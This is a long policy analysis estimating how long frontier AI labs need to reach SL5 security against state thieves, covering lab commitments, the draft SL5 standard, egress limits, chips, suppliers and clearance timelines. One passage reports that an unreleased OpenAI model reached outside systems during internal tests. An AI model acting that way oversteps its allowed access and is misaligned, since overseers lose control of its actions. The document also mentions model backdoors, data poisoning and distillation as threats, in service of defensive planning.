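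None of the figures includes time to prove that the security works. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that judging whether a real system meets its security levels is difficult and even controversial. The draft SL5 standard lets the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit a building, but a government about to take over the lab would probably want its own inspectors. Official guidance for such inspections is at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still a first public draft in July and offered basic recommendations.

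A period without detected attacks is poor evidence of security. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, Nevo recalled that the hackers behind the SolarWinds attack had about 14 months of undetected access to their victims. Inspectors can learn more from testing. Nevo's sprint would include quarterly exercises in which US intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and deception.

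Suppose each test attack is realistic and independent of the others, and inspectors want to be 95 percent confident that a top-priority attack would succeed less than half the time. They would need five failed attacks in a row, because 0.5⁵ is about 3 percent. At one attack a quarter, that takes a year from the first to the last. To show that an attack would succeed less than one time in five, they would need 14 failures in a row (0.8¹⁴ is about 4 percent), which takes more than three years. Each serious weakness the testers find would restart the count.

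Inspectors could shorten this by testing more often, or by testing parts of the system before the lab switches everything on. But if the option exists at the end of 2028 and a lab takes six months to switch it on, five clean quarterly exercises would end in mid-2030. A rule that a lab must be "at SL5" before control changes could therefore mean waiting until 2028 or until 2030, depending on how much proof it requires.

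### Where the labs stand now

No lab publishes its security level (SL), so outsiders have to judge from what they hear and what the companies disclose. Thiergart's own estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below the rest.

A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the models that labs use internally, put frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some SL4 measures. Anthropic lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network, but RAND's SL4 calls for enforcing that limit in hardware, and Anthropic enforces it only in the network.

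Together, the two assessments suggest that labs gained up to a level in a year. I would not read a trend into them, since neither is based on an inspection and two people applying the same broad scale could easily differ by half a level.

There is also reason to doubt that labs fully meet RAND's SL3, which covers insiders as well as criminal gangs. Since May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has not required protection against sophisticated insiders or any insider whom a state has compromised. A company can meet that standard and still be vulnerable to a skilled employee who wants to steal the weights, and a few SL4 measures would not make up for that.

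A lab at about SL3 still has to reach SL4 and SL5, the two levels that concern state attackers. RAND noted that cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next, so how quickly labs reached SL3 is a poor guide to how long the remaining levels will take.

### What the companies have committed to

Estimates of two or three years assume someone is doing the hardening work, but the labs' published policies commit them to little of it.

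The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious research on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public but "not hard commitments". But it promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations more closely if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too.

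This is a retreat from Anthropic's earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online version of the announcement, Anthropic also cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" without help from the national security community. RAND had published that judgment to persuade labs to start early, but Anthropic used it as a reason to promise less.

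Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) shows that the company had begun some of the research by April, when it had chosen and started two "moonshot" security projects. It has also met at least one safety goal early. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), it completed a programme for testing its safeguards in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, but that programme concerned misuse by customers, not theft.

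Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a model that reaches a "High" capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Nevo objected that the framework did not commit OpenAI to any concrete security measure or benchmark. A critique from the same year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called for the company to name the attackers it planned to resist and to adopt a goal of having SL5 available. In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and included a section on managing security risk. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

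The "Critical" rule soon became relevant when, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company tightened network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and began preparing another version of its framework. A lab can evidently make some changes quickly when it accepts the disruption. But those changes were to settings and permissions, which are among the easiest things to alter.

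Google DeepMind at least names security levels. When Nevo reviewed version 2.0 of its framework in 2025, he found that for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, the company planned only SL2, which would not stop a criminal gang, let alone a state.

Companies can revise these policies, which are voluntary except where a law requires them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A new controller could also revise the policy, so a promise to reach a given security level by a certain date is weak protection for a lab about to change hands.

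### Whether AI itself moves the dates

RAND's levels depend on attackers' capabilities, which AI is changing. In the past, mainly states had stockpiles of zero-days. Nevo explained to Rodriguez how a government can acquire them in bulk. China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report the flaws they find to the state, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels that other people use to report flaws and read every report.

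AI is now another source of zero-days. By May 2025 somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, which Thiergart called a milestone. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A criminal group with such tools may be able to do things that RAND expected only from OC4 attackers. A lab that stopped criminals in 2024 could then fall below SL3 without weakening any of its defences.

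The same tools help defenders. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that AI can automate repairs as well as find flaws. Nevo warns that attackers could still move first, because defenders usually have to evaluate a new tool, get it approved and coordinate its use before they deploy it on critical systems. Repairs also help only where people install them. RAND gives the example of the break-in at the password manager LastPass, which started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed that flaw more than two years earlier.

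Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so more known flaws do not necessarily mean proportionally more danger. RAND cites almost 30,000 critical flaws reported over about a decade, while one public database listed at least 186 flaws from 2022 that attackers had used. But if AI multiplies the number of known flaws and the share stays the same, the number attackers use grows too. These counts also leave out any zero-days a state has found and kept to itself.

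Frontier labs are better placed than most defenders because they can use their strongest models to check their own code before outsiders have access to those models. Nevo notes that leading labs may have up to billions of lines of code, and much of his software programme consists of auditing old code, rewriting it in safer forms and proving that it behaves correctly. AI could plausibly shorten all three tasks. It helps much less with constructing a guarded building or vetting an engineer, and a lab reaches SL5 only when the slowest part is ready. I therefore doubt that faster software work alone would bring the 2028/2029 target forward by much.

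In the short run, AI probably makes SL3 and SL4 harder to reach and keep, since both still rely heavily on ordinary software. The SL5 design relies on it less. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on data leaving the machines that hold the weights, which should work even if other defences fail. Easily found zero-days make such a limit more valuable but no quicker to install.

AI also affects when labs will need SL5. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a lab that is close to automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. On that schedule, labs would have the option of SL5 that same year at best. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path, labs will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

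### How far to trust the estimates

The target dates cluster between 2027 and 2029, but this is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be, because the sources overlap. Nevo led the RAND study and then wrote the sprint proposal. The SL5 Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud, appear in the acknowledgements of both the RAND report and the draft standard. These people may well be right, and few others know the subject as well. But a shared mistaken assumption, for instance about how soon chip makers will add new protections, could affect every date in the same way.

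The estimates may also reflect the incentives of the people making them. Someone who wants to start a national programme has reason to choose a period short enough to seem achievable but long enough to make delay look dangerous, and two to three years meets both conditions. A lab that would bear the burden of a measure has reason to call it infeasible. Anthropic's doubts about isolated networks deserve weight because its engineers know how its researchers work, but accepting those doubts would also spare the company a very disruptive change.

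Because nobody has yet built a complete SL5 lab, these experts have no track record on such predictions. They also give no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether Thiergart and colleagues think 2029 is almost certain or merely possible. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open in their draft whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. If companies cannot, the schedule would depend on new legal powers or classified contracts as well as engineering.

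People who want labs to move faster and a lab that doubts it can do so both expect full SL5 to take years when starting from scratch. I am much more confident in that rough timescale than in any particular year. Nevo and RAND both recommend small pilot facilities, and the time it takes to build and test one would give governments their first measured figure.

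## Engineering standards: what must be built in advance and what can be added late

Much of the delay in reaching SL5 comes from things that a lab must build or order long before it uses them. The fullest published list of these is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1) by Thiergart and colleagues. Its web edition, updated in June, has 43 controls (individual security requirements) in 10 families.

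The controls build on SP 800-53, a general NIST catalogue that high-security organisations commonly use. Thiergart and colleagues keep the catalogue's wording and add what else SL5 needs, so a lab that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. They plan for RAND's OC5 attacker, who has a budget of up to $1 billion, but unlike RAND they want to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The assets they protect include research software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out.

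The draft covers only measures that need years of planning. Later versions will add more ordinary controls, building on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. A lab that met all of the draft's 43 controls would therefore still fall short of SL5. Eleven of the 43 concern systems and communications and nine concern supply-chain risk, which suggests that much of the slow work lies in these two areas.

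### The zone that holds the weights

The design puts one network inside another. Researchers develop, train and use models on the outer one, called the SL5 Network. It has no connection to the internet or any other outside system, but it can join several sites, including city offices, over encrypted links.

Inside it are the Weight Enclaves, isolated zones that hold the weights of the models the lab has chosen to protect at SL5. Any system that needs direct access to those weights has to run in an enclave, whether it trains, runs or fine-tunes the models or studies their internal workings. An enclave accepts only code that the lab has already tested and cryptographically signed, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. The outer network has looser rules so that AI models can run research experiments in confined environments without a human fully reviewing every program.

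Each enclave has to fit inside one facility, and two enclaves may not connect directly over a network. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large to send at that rate, such as a full copy of the weights, has to travel on encrypted physical media. Where the outer network links two sites, traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

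### Buildings, chips and suppliers

All SL5 Network hardware, and every place from which someone can use the network, must be in a "Red Zone". The requirements for these zones come from the US intelligence directive on SCIFs, the rooms and buildings accredited for the most closely held secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier with soundproofing and radio shielding. There are no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors.

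Machines that process protected models also sit in shielded racks that weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The draft requires hardened, alarmed conduits for all enclave traffic that leaves the Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the normal SCIF rules. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design the shielding into the structure as far as practical, which is awkward for a lab that already occupies an ordinary data centre.

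The chip requirements concern accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run models. The draft assumes that an attacker may take over the host computer that controls an accelerator, so the accelerator itself should determine whether the host can read its memory. The chip should also hold its own keys, run only signed code, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Data would arrive encrypted and be readable only inside the chip.

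Current products provide part of this protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. An Anthropic paper on confidential computing for running models describes both building protection into the accelerator, which the SL5 draft calls for, and bridging to the accelerator from the protected area of the main processor.

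Even a well-isolated chip could leak weights if an attacker combined several permitted operations into a harmful sequence. Thiergart and colleagues point to two possible defenses. The chip's built-in software could check the order of tasks, as it does in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, a lab could bundle operations into larger units and verify that no combination of those units leaks weights. The lab could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would make the lab's software more complex.

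For suppliers, the draft mostly applies existing NIST guidance. A lab would list its suppliers by how critical they are, pass its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and inspect important parts with techniques such as X-rays. It would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The draft treats training data as another supply that an attacker could tamper with. Outside data would stay in a physically separate area until it passed screening for poisoned examples, although Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

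### Weeks, months and years

The draft identifies the slow measures but does not rank all of a lab's possible measures by lead time. The table below does, with lead times inferred from what each measure depends on. They are rough, since nobody has published measured times for a frontier lab.

| Lead time | Measure | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Delete spare copies of the weights | Finding them |
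| Weeks | Close outside connections and unused accounts | Willingness to interrupt work |
| Weeks | Require two people to approve each new copy | A management decision |
| Months | New software through which researchers use the weights | Rewriting and testing their tools |
| Months | Monitoring, and a separate network for managing machines | Specialist staff and integration |
| Months | A hardware egress limit at an existing site | Fitting daily research under the limit |
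| Years | Shielded and accredited buildings | Design, construction and inspection |
| Years | Accelerators that protect their own memory | The chip maker's design cycle |
| Years | Trusted suppliers and thorough checks on parts | Contracts with several layers of companies |

The measures in the weeks group are quick only in their simplest form. RAND generally allowed about a year for its urgent measures, which include gathering every copy of the weights. Deleting the known copies takes much less time than finding the rest, and training keeps producing more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of gaps in existing standards, points out that checkpoints, the snapshots from which a long training run recovers after a failure, are also portable copies of the model. Labs can't stop making them, because NIST reports that hardware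 in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. A lab can delete old checkpoints in weeks, but it needs months to put the storage for new ones under strict control.

Monitoring belongs in the months group partly because the usual tools don't suit training clusters. Companies normally inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a building, but most of a training cluster's traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, at rates that may make ordinary inspection infeasible. The Foundation for American Innovation therefore recommends concentrating first on the management network, which administrators use to control machines and update their built-in software. An attacker who takes over that network can spread through the whole cluster.

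It is hard to say whether the egress limit must be built in advance or can be added late. Thiergart and colleagues list it among the measures to plan years ahead, and the complete enclave does take that long. A lab could probably add a cruder hardware limit to an existing cluster sooner, if its researchers had already learned to work without moving large files. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post for chief information security officers, argues that such projects reduce productivity much more if a lab waits until security is critical. By then the engineers would have to accept whatever solution the security team could produce quickly.

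A new controller can't do much about the measures that take years after a takeover, however much money and legal power it has. Chip designers have to include security features before tapeout, when a finished design goes to the factory. If a government wants SL5 soon after it takes control of a lab, somebody, not necessarily the lab, must have ordered the chips and started the building years earlier. A government could build a site and negotiate with chip makers while the lab remained under private control, then move the weights once the site passed inspection.

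Government help could also speed up some of the slow items. Private companies must be working under a government contract to use the US Trusted Foundry programme, which could supply some components, or the strongest network encryptors certified by the National Security Agency (NSA). A contract would be enough for both, so the government would not have to take control of the lab first.

Measures added late also do not undo earlier break-ins. NIST warns that malicious code in firmware, the software built into a machine's components, can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A new controller that wiped every server on its first day could still have an intruder in its systems. It would also have to check each machine's firmware or replace the hardware, and both take far longer than the wipe.

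### How long an egress limit delays a thief

An egress limit slows theft because the minimum time to copy a file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. A 10-terabyte weight file takes about 22 hours to copy out at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second, and about 116 days at 1 megabyte per second. If the thief first compresses the file to a quarter of its size, the 116 days becomes 29.

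| Limit on outgoing data | 10-terabyte file | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte per second | 116 days | 29 days |
| 40 kilobytes per second | 7.9 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example) | About 2,850 years | About 710 years |

A limit of 1 megabyte per second gives defenders time to notice a theft but doesn't prevent one. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about 14 months, and in that time a thief could copy the full 10 terabytes more than three times at that rate. If a thief can compress the file to a quarter of its size, the lab would have to set the limit at about 40 kilobytes per second to make the theft take two years. If a tenth of the full size is enough, as RAND advises labs to assume, the limit would have to be about 16 kilobytes per second.

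These are minimum times, because they assume the thief uses the whole allowance. Normally he would share it with the lab's own work. If the allowance were 1 megabyte per second and he took only a tenth of it to avoid attention, the compressed file would take 289 days to steal instead of 29.

Keeping the weights at more sites shortens the time needed to steal them. If a lab keeps the same weights in three enclaves, each with its own outbound limit of 1 megabyte per second, a thief who has broken into all three can take a different third from each and have the whole uncompressed file in 39 days. Running the old and new sites side by side during a transfer would likewise double the total allowance, unless the controller temporarily halved each site's limit.

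Labs can still do a lot of work under a low limit, because text takes little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second carries some 250,000 tokens per second, which is enough to send out everything written by 5,000 copies of a model at 50 tokens per second each. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the volume by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or by sending out only a research plan for weaker models to carry out. They say each lab should calculate its own limit from the size of its model and the attackers it faces, and they propose no figure themselves. They warn that the method fails if the weights are not much larger than the outputs the lab needs.

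### What the limit does not stop

Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because of their size. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts, calls them "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation. Algorithmic secrets lack this protection because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. The size of the weights also doesn't stop a spy who gets an encryption key out and separately steals an encrypted drive that holds them.

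An attacker may also settle for imitating a model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training a smaller model on the answers. Every answer is legitimate traffic, and imitating the model takes far less data than copying its weights. NIST recommends logging questions and answers to detect such attacks, and cites cases that Anthropic has flagged.

The limit also does not protect against tampering, such as an attacker planting a backdoor that makes the model misbehave on a secret signal. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes separate protections against tampering, at levels matching SL4 and SL5.

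Moving the weights to a new site during a transfer would also bypass the hardware limit, because the SL5 design sends anything that large out on physical media. The lab then depends on the people who approve the copy, encrypt it, carry it and account for every drive afterwards. If a transfer requires several such moves, the limit does little to protect the weights during each one, though it still protects them before and after.

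### Unsolved engineering problems

A lab cannot sell access to a protected model from inside the SL5 Network, because the network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect that when a lab is close to automating AI research, a growing share of its best models' value will come from internal work. Such a lab could sell weaker models from ordinary data centres. To sell its best model, it would have to keep a second copy somewhere less secure, and thieves would target that copy.

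A limit on outbound data can't easily prevent the theft of model weights, because it must allow enough traffic to serve users. A million simultaneous users, each receiving 50 tokens per second, would need about 200 megabytes per second. At that rate, an attacker could copy out a 10-terabyte file in 14 hours.

RAND's August 2026 design for running finished models at SL5 avoids the problem by giving up most of what customers expect. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, described the choices behind a similar design exercise at a conference in March. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature the data centre could do without. Like RAND's design, the result has fixed software and restricted access. It also has no networking and works only intermittently. This could suit an intelligence agency that sends in a batch of questions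 and waits for the answers, but it would not work for a chatbot or for researchers who change the model every day.

Training across several sites conflicts with the rule that enclaves may not connect directly. NIST describes how Microsoft links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train one model together in almost real time. Under the SL5 draft, those sites would have to exchange large updates on physical drives. Drives could carry enough data, since a van that delivers 10 terabytes once a day moves as much as a steady 116 megabytes per second, but the accelerators would wait a day for each exchange. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround, a form of reinforcement learning in which sites combine their results daily, but they admit that training over long distances may prove infeasible. They also don't know whether any long-distance link can resist a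 leading state, even with two encryptors. The international body that Forethought proposes would face this problem from the start, because it would have data centres in several member countries.

The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists as unresolved whether suitable accelerator chips will be available in time. Spending more may not secure them, because the Foundation for American Innovation finds that buyers have little leverage over the small number of suppliers. Several labs ordering together, or a government ordering for all of them, would have more leverage. *America's Superintelligence Project* raises a supply-chain concern about where parts come from, and a better chip design would not remove it.

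Thiergart and colleagues have also left some smaller questions open, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how much shielding each rack needs. A lab that starts construction in 2027 may have to guess. Building to the strictest version everywhere would be safe but expensive. If the lab chose something cheaper, it might have to rebuild just when a transfer was due.

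### Data-centre standards in late 2026

Governments have no official standard for checking a frontier lab's data centre before taking it over. NIST said in July 2026 that AI data centres lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices specific to them. The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion that February, after comparing widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses to train frontier models.

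The think tank considers the existing standards effective for the environments they were written for. But they do not treat weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and they give operators no common vocabulary for events such as a stolen model or a poisoned run. Outside classified settings, they also rarely require adequate protection against leaking signals. Each lab therefore has to improvise, and a government comparing two labs before a merger would have no shared measure of their security.

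The Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from the high-impact version of NIST's catalogue and adding AI-specific requirements, much as the SL5 draft does. Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside" and prefer to design the whole facility for one narrow purpose. Each approach seems right for a different kind of work. A lab that changes its software every day has to keep a general-purpose system and protect it as well as it can, while a government that only wants to run a finished model can use the narrower design.

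NIST wrote its July draft with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies. The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chains and staff to a related initiative, so it omits most of the measures that take years. NIST intends the draft as groundwork for guidelines it has yet to write, although the law firm Wiley titled its client alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). According to NIST, the comment period ran until 25 September 2026.

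Other standards are in preparation. NIST (2026) held a workshop on 22 and 23 July whose programme included talks on the SL5 controls, a RAND standard for SL3 and a CAISI framework for data-centre security. Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force spoke about "AI705", which adapts the SCIF rules to AI data centres. The RAND standard may matter first, because the higher levels build on SL3.

Someone also has to check compliance with a standard. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether letting a lab's own officers accredit its buildings gives meaningful assurance. A separate RAND study outlines four models: government enforcement for developers of high-risk models, government authorisation of developers that supply federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with closer government cooperation. Outside certification has an advantage in a transfer of control,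 because a buyer or government could rely on an inspection done by someone other than the seller and could ask the same inspectors to return afterwards.

### Designs and prototypes

The SL5 draft and RAND's data-centre design are plans for facilities that nobody is known to have completed. Many of the components have been in use for years. US agencies have built SCIFs under the current directive since 2010, and network encryptors and one-way data links are established products. RAND means components like these when it says its design could be implemented with "proven technologies". The combination has no such track record, and an attacker would look for mistakes in the connections between well-tested components.

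Some prototyping has begun. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in a profile of one SL5 engineer that his team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. *Securing AI from exfiltration* also mentions the Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters. Neither source reports a test attack on a finished system. A mock data centre can show whether researchers can work under an egress limit and whether the parts fit together, but it provides much weaker evidence about whether a state could break in. Testing that would require sustained attacks by people with skills and tools close to a state's.

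## How long staff vetting takes and who needs it

Some people need access to even the best-built data centre, so a lab also has to vet its staff. The strictest vetting depends on government decisions that take months. In mid-2026, a US Top Secret clearance for a private company's employee took about eight months on average.

### The steps of a US clearance

A lab cannot grant its own staff security clearances. RAND explains that an applicant needs a US government agency as a sponsor and official duties that require access to classified information. Employees working on a classified contract can meet these conditions, but most of a lab's staff cannot.

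*Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, describes the vetting process. The agency first rates how much damage someone in the post could do, and the rating determines how deep the investigation goes. Secret access normally falls in the moderate tier and Top Secret/SCI in the high tier. The applicant gives fingerprints and completes a questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know him well. A separate official, the adjudicator, then reads their report and decides.

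Intelligence agencies often add a polygraph (lie detector) test or a psychological evaluation. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, a page for job applicants, gives an average of nine to twelve months for the whole process. A national AI project that adopted the same rules would have to plan for a similar wait.

An agency can let someone start work before vetting is complete, based on a preliminary determination that relies on clean forms, fingerprints and a few of the most informative record checks. An interim clearance gives temporary access to classified information on similarly partial evidence. These checks are a weak defence against a trained agent, because the agent's sponsors will have made sure that the paperwork is in order.

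After the final decision, continuous vetting searches records automatically and alerts officials to new information. It has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigations, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the government's main investigating agency, retired at the end of June 2026.

### Current times and backlog

The government's figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported DCSA's figures for defence companies, the closest match to an AI lab.

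| Average time in days | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination, April–June 2026 | 11 | 24 |
| Investigation alone, April–June 2026 | 57 | 82 |
| Whole process, government-wide, January–March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Whole process, defence companies, mid-2026 | 197 | 243 |

Part of the gap between the last two rows arises because the government-wide figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, while the company figures include every case. The 243 days in the company figures for Top Secret consist of 20 to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, so hiring more investigators would shorten less than half of the wait.

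The average investigation time for the fastest 90 percent of high-tier cases fell from 157 days in July–September 2025 to 67 in April–June 2026. But the backlog rose from about 101,000 cases to 121,000 in that last quarter, and the council warns that this may slow investigations again. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) put the backlog higher, at over 152,000.

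Such discrepancies are common. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without saying so. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, considers the data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight. A planner should therefore treat 243 days as about eight months and allow a margin.

AI may shorten the process. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is trying to use AI for many small decisions that it then passes up to a human. Average times for that same quarter were still much longer than hours.

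### A lab of 3,000 people

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees and the government agrees to start 1,000 Top Secret cases a year for it, spread evenly. If every case takes 243 days, the last one starts after three years and ends about eight months later.

Far fewer people may need this vetting. Nevo told AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the labs would not require direct read access to the full model's weights, and he expects the SL5 rules to affect only small groups. RAND's SL3 caps on access to the weights (100, 50 and 20 people) suggest a rough total of 170 if nobody belongs to two groups. Another 30 technicians and security staff would bring it to 200.

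| Who is vetted | People | All cases start at once | 1,000 cases start each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access to the weights, and support staff | 200 | 8 months | 10 months |
| Everyone who uses the protected network (assumed) | 1,000 | 8 months | 20 months |
| The whole lab | 3,000 | 8 months | 44 months |

The rows differ only because of the queue. A government that gave the lab priority could start all 3,000 cases at once, which would add only about 2.5 percent to a backlog of 121,000. But the table uses the average time for every case. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that many candidates wait six months to a year, and some Top Secret candidates wait longer. A lab that needs every member of a small team cleared would have to wait for the team's slowest case.

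The middle row is there because the SL5 draft may require more vetting than Nevo's remark suggests. In the March version, Thiergart and colleagues allow only people in the highest vetting tier to enter a Red Zone unescorted, and all work on the SL5 Network takes place in a Red Zone. Ordinary researchers would therefore need either top-tier vetting or a constant escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of one control, covers unescorted access to the Weight Enclaves, which brings the number of people who need top-tier vetting closer to 200.

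Vetting only 200 people also does little to protect algorithmic secrets, so the middle row is more realistic if the new controller wants to protect those from states too.

Some government laboratories already vet only a few of their staff. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory is an unclassified site, but a limited number of staff must hold clearances for their work, according to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*.

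### What a private lab may check

A lab can do a good deal of vetting before any transfer without the state's help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends matching the checks to each employee's access. For most staff, the lab would check immigration status and official lists of restricted people. For those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge, it would also look at regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

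State law limits how a lab can vet staff. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. Federal law also bars most private employers from requiring polygraph tests.

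Only the state can search its own intelligence files or grant a clearance. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would partly solve the problem Lyons described without requiring a change of control.

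For labs without such a partnership, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the clearance system. The lab assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5). Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire, and the lab checks it against sources a company can lawfully use. For the two highest levels, the lab also interviews the employee and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

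Obligations also increase with access. At SenL-3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they give notice of travel, and at SenL-5, they accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people, at least one of them at SenL-5, must approve operations on the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and use the two-person rule partly to make up for those limits. They haven't settled how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. The SL5 Task Force considers a formal government partnership the stronger option, but says this may require new legal authority.

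Nevo cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for changing employment law to allow better screening. Private companies run most US nuclear power plants, and federal rules require them to screen anyone who will enter the protected areas without an escort. The companies check identity, work history, credit and character, arrange a psychological assessment, and send fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check. They then decide whom to admit. A similar law for AI labs would let their current owners carry out stronger checks well before a transfer. It would have to go further on foreign ties, because the nuclear rules mainly address sabotage, and labs also need to prevent scientists from secretly copying their work.

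### Resignations, refusals and empty posts

The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. AI researchers have unusually good job options elsewhere. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. SL5 vetting is less drastic, but some people would still leave.

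If a tenth of the staff asked to undergo vetting fail, refuse or resign, a lab that vets 200 people loses 20, while one that vets all 3,000 loses 300. Hiring for the vetted posts would also be permanently slower. If 30 of the 200 leave each year and each replacement waits 243 days for vetting, about 20 posts are empty or filled provisionally at any time.

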